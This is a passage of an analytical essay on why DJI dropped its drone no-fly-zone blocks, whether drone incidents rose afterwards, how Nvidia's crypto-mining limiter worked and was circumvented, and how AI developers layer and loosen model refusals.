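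DJI also pointed out that no regulator had mandated geofencing in over a decade. Hollister asked whether regulators had held back because most drones already had it. Welsh disagreed. He thought it would make no sense for a regulator to worry about DJI drones but ignore French or American ones, and he suspected that regulators had decided against a mandate because of the unlock applications it would generate. Both explanations may be partly right. The experiments described earlier, in which voluntary programmes made people less inclined to seek strict rules, support Hollister's suggestion. Leswing also wrote in 2015 that the failure of Schumer's bill might not matter because the industry seemed ready to deal with the problem itself. If Hollister was right, DJI's safeguard helped to prevent a mandate, and DJI later gave the lack of a mandate as a reason to end the safeguard.

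The arrival of Remote ID, a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position and its operator's location, fits the timing better. DJI told Hunterbrook Media that the American requirement had taken effect in early 2024. DJI had already accepted traceability as a substitute for blocking in 2015, when it let users unlock zones if they left a trace. But unlike the block, which kept drones out, a trace helps the authorities find a pilot only after a drone has entered a zone. Drones under 250 grams do not need Remote ID, and Engadget noted that DJI had geofenced those as well, so removing the block left them with only the warning.

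Another reason was that GEO's airport zones, which followed the ICAO standard, did not always match the FAA's maps, so pilots could be blocked where the FAA allowed flight. This mismatch did not justify removing the block, since DJI could have redrawn its zones to follow the FAA's lines.

The complaint about double permission is the most convincing. The FAA's automated service, LAANC (Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability), lets a pilot get instant approval to fly in controlled airspace near an airport. The same pilot might then have to apply to DJI and wait for someone there to read the application. Welsh estimated that about half of urban areas in the United States lie in controlled airspace. He gave the example of a roof survey, a short, low flight for which the FAA might approve a particular time slot. If DJI answered after the slot had ended, the operator might lose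 the job.

Actual waiting times are less clear. DJI's target was an hour, but DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* reports waits of hours or days. The delays mattered most to emergency services. Wayne Baker, who handles public safety at DJI, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when nobody had time to apply for permission. DJI's programme to speed up access for these agencies still failed when pilots went to help in another area or changed their logins. Baker said DJI had no evidence that a late unlock had led to a death or injury, though he thought one could infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

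DJI might have been able to adopt a narrower remedy by linking its system to LAANC, so that an FAA approval opened the zone automatically. It would have had to repeat that work for every country with its own approval system. DJI did not discuss the idea in either of its two January 2025 posts.

### A million requests a year

In April 2025, Welsh told the Associated Press that DJI had processed more than one million unlock requests in the previous year and that "they all had to be reviewed individually" (published in The Independent as *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*). He also said that no other manufacturer was using geofencing. The January posts had not mentioned either point.

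A million requests a year is about 2,700 a day. If we assume that each took five minutes to review, the total was some 83,000 hours, the work of about 46 full-time employees. At ten minutes each, it would take over 90 employees. The world's largest drone maker could afford that, which makes it easier to believe Welsh's statement to Hollister that saving money was never really a focus. But DJI could not easily let the number of requests keep growing. The figure is for 2024, when DJI had already removed its blocks in Britain and several EU countries. It had fewer zones to unlock and still found the applications "really hard to handle".

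Most of this review work probably prevented very little. Welsh described the applications as overwhelmingly legitimate, and someone planning to fly where he shouldn't was unlikely to apply. Any safety the block provided came from people who gave up when their drone stopped at the edge of a zone. DJI's reviewers never saw those people, but they had to read every application from roofers, surveyors and fire crews who mostly had every right to fly.

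The block therefore became more disruptive as more businesses and public agencies took up drones, because more of the people it stopped had permission to fly there. Warnings don't have this problem, because a pilot with permission can dismiss one in seconds.

### What rivals did

Welsh's claim about other manufacturers is close to correct for the American market, but as a general statement it needs qualifying.

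"No geofence restrictions" was often a selling point for Autel, another Chinese drone maker, according to DroneDJ's *Autel EVO II gets compulsory No-Fly Zone geofencing database* (2021). Autelpilot, a seller of Autel drones, told customers that DJI's restrictions were "often frustrating". Schulman complained in 2021, while still at DJI, that several competitors marketed their drones as easier to use or more capable because they lacked geofencing.

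In the summer of 2021 Autel added a database of no-fly zones to its EVO II drone. American users got only a notification and could still take off. Autel told customers that it would restrict them only in countries that required it. Pilot Institute's *Autel Updates the No-Fly Zone Database for the Evo 2 Drone* (2021) explains that an earlier Autel model had used no-fly zones only in China, the one country that then enforced such a rule. Autel was therefore able to block flights and did so where the law required it.

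A voluntary exception also appears in Autelpilot's *Autel Drone is About To Update The Drone No-fly Zone*, which announced take-off locks in certain sensitive areas to keep the company's products out of violent conflicts. The locks seem to have been aimed at war zones rather than airports, but they were still hard blocks that a company other than DJI had chosen to build.

The rest of the industry did not follow DJI, though for a short time it looked as if it might. Leswing reported that the American company 3D Robotics introduced its own geofencing feature in November 2015, the same week that DJI announced GEO, and that a smaller firm, Hexo, supported the idea but had not fully adopted it. In 2021, however, Schulman wrote that no other manufacturer had taken such measures. Mary-Lou Smulders of Dedrone, which sells drone detection, told Commercial UAV News in 2025 that neither Autel nor the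 American maker Skydio had imposed comparable limits.

That makes competition a less convincing explanation. DJI had kept its block for years while rivals sold drones without one. Commercial UAV News estimated that DJI still made 70% to 80% of the drones operating in the United States in early 2025. DJI may have lost some professional customers to Autel, but nobody has published evidence that it lost enough sales to force it to act. Of the firms in the invented example, DJI looks more like the market leader whose running costs rise than the one whose rival takes 10 from it.

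### Cost, responsibility or politics

The timing raised suspicion of a political motive. The House of Representatives had voted in September 2024 for a bill that would effectively ban new DJI drones, and a defence law passed that December set a one-year deadline for a security review, after which the ban would follow automatically. Smulders mentioned retaliation as one theory and competition as another. Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* said it was unclear whether American import restrictions had played a part.

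Retaliation would not explain the earlier change in Europe or the later one worldwide. It would also have been a strange tactic, because DJI was trying to persuade Washington that its drones were safe, and no longer blocking flights over the White House gave its opponents a new argument.

A milder political explanation is harder to dismiss. Smulders believed that DJI had adopted geofencing partly to win acceptance from the American authorities. If he was right, geofencing was earning DJI little goodwill by 2024, when Congress was preparing to ban its drones despite more than a decade of the restrictions. DJI would then have had one less reason to keep the system, even if it had no wish to punish anyone. However, this explains the American decision better than the European one, and DJI denies that politics influenced either.

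The workload and customer complaints probably explain why DJI acted when it did. Both had grown steadily, and DJI faced them in Europe as well as in America. Welsh said the requests to remove the zones had come mainly from government users, such as the police and fire agencies that DJI had most reason to keep happy. His figure of a million applications comes from the company itself, but it is more believable because it is specific and helps DJI's public case less than the argument about responsibility does.

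They do not explain why DJI removed the block even at the most sensitive places. When Hollister asked about this, Welsh answered that DJI had considered keeping the block there but decided against it, because it would still have taken responsibility away from the operator. Keeping a few such zones would have cost almost nothing. In 2015 DJI had closed central Washington with no possibility of an unlock, and a zone without exceptions needs no staff to review applications. Few customers would have needed to fly there for work. The decision to open even those places is the best evidence that DJI meant what it said about responsibility, but the company may also have wanted to avoid blame. With a short list of protected sites, it would have had to choose which ones deserved a block, and would have been blamed when a drone hit one it had left out.

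## Whether drone incidents rose after the no-fly zones ended

Companies that sell drone-detection equipment expected more incidents when DJI replaced its blocks with warnings. In an article quoted by Commercial UAV News, Tom Adams of DroneShield wrote that "we will most certainly see an increase". Reported sightings near American airports rose by roughly 10% in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they were back to about their level of two years earlier. The change doesn't seem to have had a large, lasting effect, though the counts are too crude to rule out a small one.

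A fair test would compare the same seasons before and after January 2025, since people fly drones more in summer. The same people would have to look for drones in the same way throughout. The test would also have to separate DJI drones with the update from DJI drones without it and from rival makes. Sighting reports can't do that, because a pilot who glimpses a drone for a second can't tell which software it is running.

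### Sightings near airports

The FAA publishes drone reports from pilots, the public and the police by quarter on its page *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives the totals from April 2025 onwards. For earlier years, *Analyzing Trends in UAS Altitude Deviations in the United States* (Kashyap, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives monthly counts of the reports in the FAA's database. The figure for early 2025 comes from *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (The Debrief, 2025).

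| Quarter | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 451 | 411 | 297 | 314 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | 920 | 587 | 576 | 554 | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | 646 | 456 | 421 | 391 | 532 | – |
| October to December | 441 | 259 | 320 | 355 | 304 | – |

Kashyap and colleagues dropped reports that gave no altitude, so their figures for 2021 to 2024 are about 5% below the FAA's own totals. For the first quarter of 2024, they counted 314 sightings and the FAA counted 327. Adjusting for this gives about 1,690 sightings in 2024, compared with 1,864 in 2025.

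The near-doubling in Magill's headline is mostly due to the weather, since it compares spring 2026 with the winter before it. Corrected for the missing reports, sightings in 2025 were about 6% higher than a year earlier in April to June, about 30% higher in July to September, and about 18% lower in October to December. The first half of 2026 had 921 sightings, compared with roughly 907 in the first half of 2024.

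The rise in incidents in summer 2025 is the best evidence that removing the block mattered. Between 2021 and 2024, while DJI still blocked flights in the United States, incidents never rose by more than 24% from the same quarter a year earlier. But if the removal caused the summer rise, the effect should have grown as more owners installed the update, and instead it disappeared in autumn. The comparison with autumn 2024 is slightly unfair, because a scare about mystery drones over New Jersey swelled the count late that year, but autumn 2025 was also a little below autumn 2023, when there was no such scare.

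The number of reports also changes a lot for reasons unrelated to geofencing. In 2021, when DJI's block was fully in force, the FAA received at least 2,595 reports (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023, *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions*), almost 40% more than in 2025. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that safety tests for hobbyists, drone registration and the FAA's instant-approval service brought the number down after 2021, but they can't tell from their data which of these worked, if any did.

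### The 26% rise in early 2025

The most widely repeated figure is a rise of about 26% in the first quarter of 2025, when the FAA received 411 drone reports, up from 327 a year earlier. An opinion article on Fox News by the head of a drone company repeated the comparison and called the reports "illegal drone incursions", although nobody had confirmed most of them.

The figure is weak evidence about DJI. The quarter began 12 days before the change, and owners then had to install the update. The New Jersey scare had also just prompted people across the country to watch for drones. Some authorities were watching more closely too. Newsday reports that the sheriff's office in Suffolk County, New York, increased its monitoring around a Long Island airport that January. The comparison quarter, early 2024, had fairly few sightings, while early 2022 had at least as many as early 2025. By early 2026,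 when more drones must have had the new software, the number had fallen to 320.

### What a sighting is worth

Some of the objects in these reports are not drones. Wallace and colleagues quote the FAA acknowledging that it cannot verify whether a sighted object was a drone. In August 2021 several news outlets reported that an airliner leaving Chicago had hit a drone, but the FAA later said it had probably hit a Mylar balloon. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported striking a drone at about 3,000 feet on the way into New York's Kennedy Airport. Magill writes that the inspection afterwards found no damage.

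Many real drones were probably also outside the area DJI had blocked. Kashyap and colleagues cite a finding by Howard that 32% of the drones in reports from 2020 and 2021 were above 4,000 feet. An airliner on a standard three-degree approach passes through 4,000 feet about 23 km from the runway. DJI's Restricted Zone ended 3 km from the runway, so removing it could hardly affect a sighting 23 km away.

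Near misses are a more serious measure, but there are too few of them to reveal a small change from one year to the next. An Associated Press analysis published in The Independent used a NASA database of voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers. In 2024, drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reported near midair collisions involving passenger planes taking off or landing at the 30 busiest American airports. That was before DJI ended its no-fly zones in the United States, so the finding describes the risk while they were still in place. The share could also rise if other kinds of near miss became rarer. The analysis found 122 near misses with drones over the past decade, about 12 a year, so a rise to 15 the next year could easily be chance.

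Radio sensors would be a better test. Wallace and colleagues ran a DJI receiver on a hotel roof at Dallas-Fort Worth airport almost continuously from late 2018 to September 2021. It picked up the radio link between each DJI drone and its controller and logged the drone's serial number, position and height, whether or not a pilot had seen it. A similar receiver running through January 2025 could have counted how many DJI drones entered the no-fly zones before and after the change. The research alliance ASSURE tried something similar for the FAA with Remote ID sensors in *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, but the signal's short range and restricted access to large hub airports limited its data.

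### Drones over wildfires

Drone sightings over wildfires rose far more sharply, but mostly because of two fires in Los Angeles. The US Forest Service recorded 218 sightings in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026). Of the 218, 184 came from the Eaton and Palisades fires, which broke out on 7 January, six days before DJI's change.

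Avitt does not say how many of the 184 came before 13 January. Even with the dates, the comparison would be difficult because the counting method changed during the fires. Shortly after a drone hit a firefighting plane on 9 January, the FBI and the county's fire and sheriff's departments formed a team with equipment that detects a drone the moment someone turns it on. On one day the team made 49 detections and intercepts. At other fires, detection depends on visibility and available equipment, so the earlier totals were probably too low. These fires were also on the edge of a huge city, where many people own drones.

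Excluding the two Los Angeles fires, the Forest Service had 34 drone sightings in 2025, compared with an average of 18 over the previous seven years. This increase is more relevant to DJI's change than the headline figure, but the numbers are so small that one or two fires near a town could account for it.

The Department of the Interior's *No Drone Zone Near Wildfires* (2026) reports 53 incursions in 2025, of which 44 interfered with or threatened aerial firefighting. This total probably differs from the Forest Service's because the Forest Service belongs to the Department of Agriculture, and each department logs only the incursions at fires it manages. Neither department explains how it counts incursions at fires that both fought, so adding the two totals could count some twice.

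### The Super Scooper collision

On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann, a computer game developer, launched a DJI drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to see whether the Palisades fire had destroyed a friend's house. The FAA had closed the airspace around the fires to drones. Akemann flew it at least 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it, and it hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane with two crew on board. The plane landed safely, and maintenance staff then found a hole of about three inches by six in the left wing.

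The plane was out of service for four days. Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, and a judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, as Courthouse News reported in *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). Prison is unusual for a misdemeanour, but the judge said Akemann could have brought the plane down and that others needed a deterrent.

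In a statement published by NBC Los Angeles, his lawyers listed his reliance on DJI's geofencing, and "the failure of that feature", among the mitigating factors. This is the defence's account, not a finding by the court. The Justice Department's summary of the plea agreement, *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), doesn't mention geofencing, and neither does Courthouse News's report of the judge's reasons.

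The claim is still plausible. According to the helicopter magazine HeliOps, the drones' software included the boundaries of the FAA's restriction as a geofence. But a drone that had not been online would not have received the geofence, and pilots could unlock this zone themselves. Either could explain how Akemann's drone entered the zone.

DJI's new policy cannot explain the collision, which happened four days before the company removed the block. In an article about the Forest Service figures, DroneXL wrongly called the collision "a real-world test" of the switch to warnings. Hunterbrook Media used it to illustrate the danger of a "non-geofenced" DJI drone, although DJI was still geofencing at the time. If anything, the collision tested the old system. So did a DJI Mavic 3 Pro flight the same month at Cape Canaveral, the Florida launch site, where the pilot met no flight restriction, according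 to DroneDJ.

### Pilots who ignored a warning or expected a block

A man was later prosecuted for flying a drone over Truist Park, a stadium near Atlanta, during baseball's All-Star Game in July 2025. According to the Justice Department, he kept flying after the drone's controller displayed a warning about the restriction. If the drone was a DJI, the company's old no-fly system might have blocked the flight.

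The other case comes from Portland, Oregon, where a man flew near a federal building in September 2025 despite a temporary ban. His lawyer, Haub (2025), told the court in *Sentencing Letter* that the man had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. A defence lawyer has good reason to say this, and Haub doesn't name the brand. But if it was a DJI, the company had removed that block eight months earlier. Akemann's lawyers made a similar argument about a block that still existed. A safeguard can make people careless about checking the rules themselves, and some will stay careless after the company removes it. A warning should correct the mistake if the drone has received the restriction and the pilot reads the screen.

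### DJI's claim about Europe

DJI has said that it saw no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the no-fly zones ended there. Britain would be the best place to check, because the UK Airprox Board assesses reported near misses in British airspace. One could compare its drone cases for 2023, the last year of the no-fly zones, with those for 2024. Without such a comparison, the claim depends on DJI's word, and there may be no evidence because nobody looked closely.

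Later years would be less useful for judging the effect of ending the no-fly zones. The Debrief reports that European officials suspect Russia is behind many of the drone flights near military sites. Such flights would raise the incident count even if every DJI owner followed the rules.

### How large an effect could the figures hide?

Part of the American rise in 2025 may reflect more drones in the air. One in five operators of crop-spraying and other farm aircraft reported an unsafe encounter with a drone that year, a sharp increase according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. Most farmland was never inside a no-fly zone, so DJI's change can explain little of that increase.

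A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in the airport data. Suppose, using invented figures, that DJI makes 75% of drones, that half of its owners have installed the update, and that those owners now enter closed zones 20% more often. Incursions by all drones would then rise by 7.5%. If only half of all sightings involve a real drone in a place that DJI used to block, sightings would rise by less than 4%. The year to June 2026 had about 4% more sightings than 2024, which is consistent with either an effect of this size or no effect.

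If the updated drones had entered closed zones twice as often, the same calculation gives a rise of about 19%. A rise that large should probably have been visible in 2026, unless something else was reducing sightings. So the predictions of a surge look wrong, but DJI's block may still have been preventing some incursions when the company removed it. One condition for blaming commercial pressure was that the safeguard still prevented some harm, and we can't tell from the incident figures whether DJI's did.

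## Nvidia's mining limiter: how it worked, failed and was switched off

Nvidia had to defend its limiter against cryptocurrency miners who could make money by defeating it, since doing so could double a card's output, whereas most drone owners gain little by defeating a no-fly zone.

### Why miners wanted gaming cards

Ethereum paid new coins to whoever first found a number that solved a puzzle, and the only way to find one was to keep guessing. A processor's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, given here in millions (MH/s). For each guess, the processor had to fetch data from random places in a large file, so its hash rate depended mostly on how fast its memory was. Graphics cards have very fast memory because games need it, so they were also good at mining Ethereum.

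In early 2021 a miner could earn about $15 a day with an RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to Smith and Cutress's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, so fewer reached the shops.

Mining was only one cause of the shortage, so even a perfect limit on mining would have solved only part of it. Tom's Hardware's *SEC Fines Nvidia $5.5 Million for Insufficient Crypto Disclosures* also lists pandemic problems with production and shipping, demand for gaming PCs from people stuck at home, and scalpers reselling cards at a profit.

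### How the limiter worked

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. When the card's driver detected specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm, it cut the hash rate by about half. No law required the limiter, unlike the limits on the chips that Nvidia later designed for China under American export rules.

Smith explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021) that Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it consisted almost entirely of random memory reads, unlike games and most other heavy computing. Smith had not seen the limiter slow down anything other than mining on the RTX 3060. The limit hardly affected other customers and nobody had to review requests for exceptions, so Nvidia avoided the problem that wore DJI down.

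Smith and Cutress doubted that a limit in the driver would last, because once miners cracked one driver, everyone with an RTX 3060 could use it. Nvidia's public relations director, Bryan Del Rizzo, replied that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. He said the driver's handshake with the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

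Nvidia disclosed little more than that, but reviewers worked out what some of the components did. The driver detected mining and triggered the slowdown. The card accepted only drivers and firmware with Nvidia's digital signature, which was meant to block altered versions. On later cards, the firmware also rejected drivers below a certain version number. Nvidia did not explain what the chip itself did.

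### What Nvidia stood to gain

Wuebbling presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to sell miners and gamers different cards. When an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Together with the limiter, Nvidia announced mining cards called CMP (Cryptocurrency Mining Processor). These had no display outputs, so miners could not resell them to gamers in the same way. Nvidia could also charge miners whatever they would pay for a CMP without raising the price of its gaming cards.

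The best evidence of Nvidia's motives comes from the previous mining boom, when it had already sold mining cards under the CMP name in 2017. *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes senior managers who wanted to sell to miners while sheltering the gaming business and protecting gamers' supply. Those were the same aims as in 2021, so Nvidia's public explanation of the limiter was probably true but incomplete.

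The SEC's case concerned two quarterly reports from 2017. The price of Ethereum's currency rose from under $10 to nearly $800 that year, and some of Nvidia's sales staff, especially in China, reported that miners were buying gaming cards. Gaming revenue rose 52% from a year earlier in one quarter and 25% in the other. Nvidia told investors that mining had contributed to sales of its mining cards, but not that mining was a significant factor in the growth of gaming sales. This mattered to investors because sales to miners could vanish when cryptocurrency prices fell.

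In May 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million, about five hours of its revenue in the financial year concerned, to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The settlement did not involve the limiter, which Nvidia introduced more than three years after the reports in question, but it shows that the company had struggled to separate miners from gamers in its accounts as well as in the shops. Even in February 2022, when nearly all its new desktop gaming cards had the limiter, Nvidia acknowledged in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

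### How miners got round the limit

Nvidia caused the first breach by mistake. In March 2021, about two weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the company released a test driver, version 470.05, with code meant for internal use that switched off the limiter in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not recall existing copies, which had no expiry date, as Smith noted in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021).

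The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because it still checked the width of the card's data connection to the computer, which is often narrow in machines that hold many mining cards. But even a working limiter only made miners wait longer to recover the card's price, as long as Ethereum's price held up. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit could make about $5 a day in profit. At its list price of $329, which few buyers could find, the card would pay for itself in about 66 days, or about 132 days if the limiter halved the profit.

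Nvidia restored the limit with a new driver, version 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, and began shipping revised RTX 3060 cards in mid-May. In late May it added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had gone on sale without it, so Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, promised a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label on the box and in shop listings. Smith suspected that Nvidia also needed the label for legal reasons, since it was selling a more restricted product under the same name. Nvidia left the RTX 3090 unrestricted. Miners were less interested in that card because, at $1,500, it took longer to earn back its price.

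Mining software gradually recovered the lost speed. By August 2021 a program from the mining company NiceHash could reach about 70% of a card's full hash rate. Other miners got more out of their cards by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time. Some supposed workarounds just installed malware. In December 2021 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said a complete unlock would be impossible, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. Five months later NiceHash released a complete unlock for every model with the limiter except the RTX 3050 and one version of the RTX 3080, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022).

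Partial workarounds may also have hurt sales of the mining cards. The table uses figures that Smith and Cutress collected to compare an RTX 3080 with the CMP 90HX, the fastest of the four mining cards Nvidia announced in February 2021. The two rows for a slowed RTX 3080 are calculations that assume it draws as much power as at full speed.

| Card | Hash rate (MH/s) | Power (watts) | MH/s per watt |
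|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 at full speed | 98 | 224 | 0.44 |
| RTX 3080 at 70% | 69 | 224 | 0.31 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 | 320 | 0.27 |
| RTX 3080 at half speed | 49 | 224 | 0.22 |

With the limiter fully working, the CMP card mined more per watt than the gaming card. At 70% of full speed, the gaming card already mined more per watt, and its owner could sell it to a gamer afterwards. The CMP card then had to compete on price and availability. A slowed card may well draw less power, which would make the gaming card even more efficient than this comparison suggests.

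Nvidia sold $550 million worth of CMP cards in the financial year that ended in January 2022, about 2% of its revenue. Of this, $421 million came in the first two quarters, $105 million in the third and $24 million in the fourth. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's latest earnings report contains some good news for gamers* (2022) took the fall as a sign that miners were buying less as cryptocurrency prices dropped. But the sales figures would also fit some miners going back to gaming cards, since the third quarter began in August 2021, the month in which NiceHash reached 70%.

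### The hackers' demand

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems. It claimed to have copied at least a terabyte of data and threatened to sell or publish some of it unless Nvidia removed the limiter from its RTX 30-series cards. The group said it wanted to help the "mining and gaming community". PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* (2022) pointed out that removing the limiter would help miners, but that it was hard to see how it would help gamers.

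Lapsus$ then also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers permanently open source. Brett Callow, a threat analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told The Daily Swig that he couldn't think of another incident with such odd, non-cash demands (*Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*, 2022). Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' credentials and confidential information and had begun to leak them. It kept the limiter for about seven more months, so the threat probably had little to do with its eventual removal.

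### Whether gamers got more cards

There is little evidence that the limiter improved supply or prices. Wuebbling had promised "more GeForce cards at better prices", but cards remained scarce throughout 2021, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia expects graphics card supply to improve in the second half* (2022). Kress said cards with the limiter were Nvidia's most effective way of dealing with gamers' shortages. That is the company's own assessment, and Nvidia could not have measured the effect very well because it had limited visibility into miners' purchases.

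Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The timing does not suggest that the limiter was the cause, because its effect should have been greatest in the summer of 2021, before NiceHash recovered most of the lost speed. However, shops may still have been selling older, unrestricted cards that summer. Mining demand also seemed to be falling by early 2022, which would have freed cards for gamers with or without a limiter.

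The limiter could still have helped some gamers without bringing prices down. It could change who bought the cards but not increase the supply, so if gamers alone wanted more cards than were available, prices would have stayed high. A better test would compare what buyers paid for the same model with and without the LHR label in the second half of 2021. A lower price for labelled cards would suggest that the limiter had deterred miners.

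The mining cards could also have taken supply from gamers if Nvidia had made them from chips that would otherwise have gone into gaming cards. Wuebbling said this did not happen, because CMP chips did not meet the specifications for a gaming card. Smith and Cutress thought the CMP chips might be ones with faulty video circuits, which would support Wuebbling's claim, or newly made ones, which could have used factory capacity.

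### The removal, and why speeds rose by only 37%

In October 2022, about a month after Ethereum ended mining, Nvidia released driver 522.25, and owners noticed that their cards mined faster.

PC Gamer tested the new driver by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that had split from Ethereum in 2016 and still used almost the same algorithm. An RTX 3080 Ti mined at 75 MH/s on an older driver and just over 103 MH/s on the new one, a gain of 37%.

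That gain is smaller than the 100% expected from removing a limiter that halved the speed, because the card was already running at 73% of its full speed before the new driver. PC Gamer's mining program was probably already bypassing part of the limit. PC Gamer did not say so, but 73% is close to the 70% that NiceHash had reached in August 2021.

A Reddit user with the same model reached 112 MH/s on the new driver, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*. If that was the card's full speed, PC Gamer's 75 MH/s was 67% of it. The Reddit user's mining program had no built-in workaround, so the extra speed must have come from Nvidia's driver.

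### Why Nvidia removed it

The end of Ethereum mining best explains when Nvidia switched the limiter off. Nvidia was also moving to its next generation of cards, starting with the RTX 4090, and PC Gamer had seen no sign that the new card had a limiter. Keeping the limiter on older cards would have meant maintaining code to restrict an activity that had almost disappeared.

Circumvention made it easier for Nvidia to switch off the limiter but probably did not prompt the decision. NiceHash had unlocked most cards in May 2022, and Nvidia left the limiter in place for another five months. The limiter still slowed miners who used other software, so it had some use until Ethereum mining ended.

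Some observers suspected that Nvidia wanted the remaining miners to buy its unsold cards, and Digital Trends thought this possible. Nvidia certainly had too many cards. Game Industry Library (2023), summarising the company's annual report, gives $2.17 billion in inventory write-downs and a 25% fall in graphics segment revenue for the financial year to January 2023. The write-downs cover the whole company, so they do not show how many RTX 30-series cards were left over.

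But those miners had little reason to buy. PC Gamer calculated that a card using about 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even on Ethereum Classic, nearly six times what the RTX 3080 Ti managed without the limiter. Nvidia would also presumably have told miners about the change if it had been trying to attract them. It may have hoped that word would spread without annoying gamers, and word did spread through Reddit and YouTube, but that didn't make mining with the cards profitable.

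The surplus also suggests that the limiter failed at one of its commercial purposes, which was to prevent another flood of used cards like the one in 2018. Digital Trends reported that the end of Ethereum mining had flooded the market with used cards. Nvidia had sold many unrestricted cards before it introduced the limiter, and miners had kept buying the restricted ones.

The removal is therefore poor evidence that commercial pressure ends safeguards. The limiter had put Nvidia under little commercial pressure even before Ethereum mining ended. During the shortage, Nvidia could sell a card to a gamer if a miner turned it down, and its main rival, AMD, could not meet demand either. Nvidia's equivalent of the 10 in lost sales in the invented example of two companies was therefore close to zero.

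A real test of Nvidia's commitment to the limiter would have required a time when mining was still profitable but gamers were no longer buying every card. The summer of 2022 came closest, because cards were easier to find and Ethereum mining had not yet ended. Nvidia kept the limiter through that summer, but it probably lost few sales by doing so, since NiceHash's software already gave miners most of what they would have gained if Nvidia had removed it.

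## How AI developers have loosened what their models refuse

DJI and Nvidia each ended a limit with a software update. Several times a year, AI developers change what their models refuse. Between 2024 and late 2026, they relaxed their rules on political topics, pictures of real people and military customers, but tightened those on teenagers, biological weapons and hacking.

### What produces a refusal

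Four layers can stop a request: a written policy, the model's training, separate filters, and rules about accounts.

OpenAI's written policy, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets out what its models should decline. The only content it bans outright is sexual material involving minors. The model must also withhold "restricted" content, such as instructions for making a weapon, although it may translate or summarise such material if the user supplies it. It may produce "sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore, only in suitable contexts, such as medicine, history or art. Users cannot override these rules, but many others are only defaults that they can change. OpenAI gives the example of a user who switches off the default against insults by asking the model to mock him.

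*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to follow the policy. The company first gives a model requests along with the relevant safety rules, and records its reasoning and answers. It then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed, so that the model learns to apply them from memory. Later, automated graders score new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

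A classifier is a separate program that labels text or images. It can block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, even if the model itself would have complied.

Account rules apply to users rather than individual requests. The developer publishes them in a usage policy and can penalize users who break them. Anthropic, for instance, has reserved the right to warn users, change their safety settings or suspend their access.

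Developers can loosen refusals and rely more on penalties for misuse. OpenAI wants its model to tell a shop owner how shoplifters work, although a thief could ask the same question. The company treats the thief's question as misuse by the user, who may lose his account. DJI made a similar trade when it let pilots unlock no-fly zones if they left a record that could be traced to them. In both cases, any penalty comes after the user has got what he wanted.

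One layer of safeguards can also expose failures in another. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The table shows which layer each of the main changes affected.

| Date | Change | Layer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its explicit ban on military uses | Account rules | Looser |
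| November 2024 | Meta lets US defence agencies use its Llama models | Licence terms | Looser |
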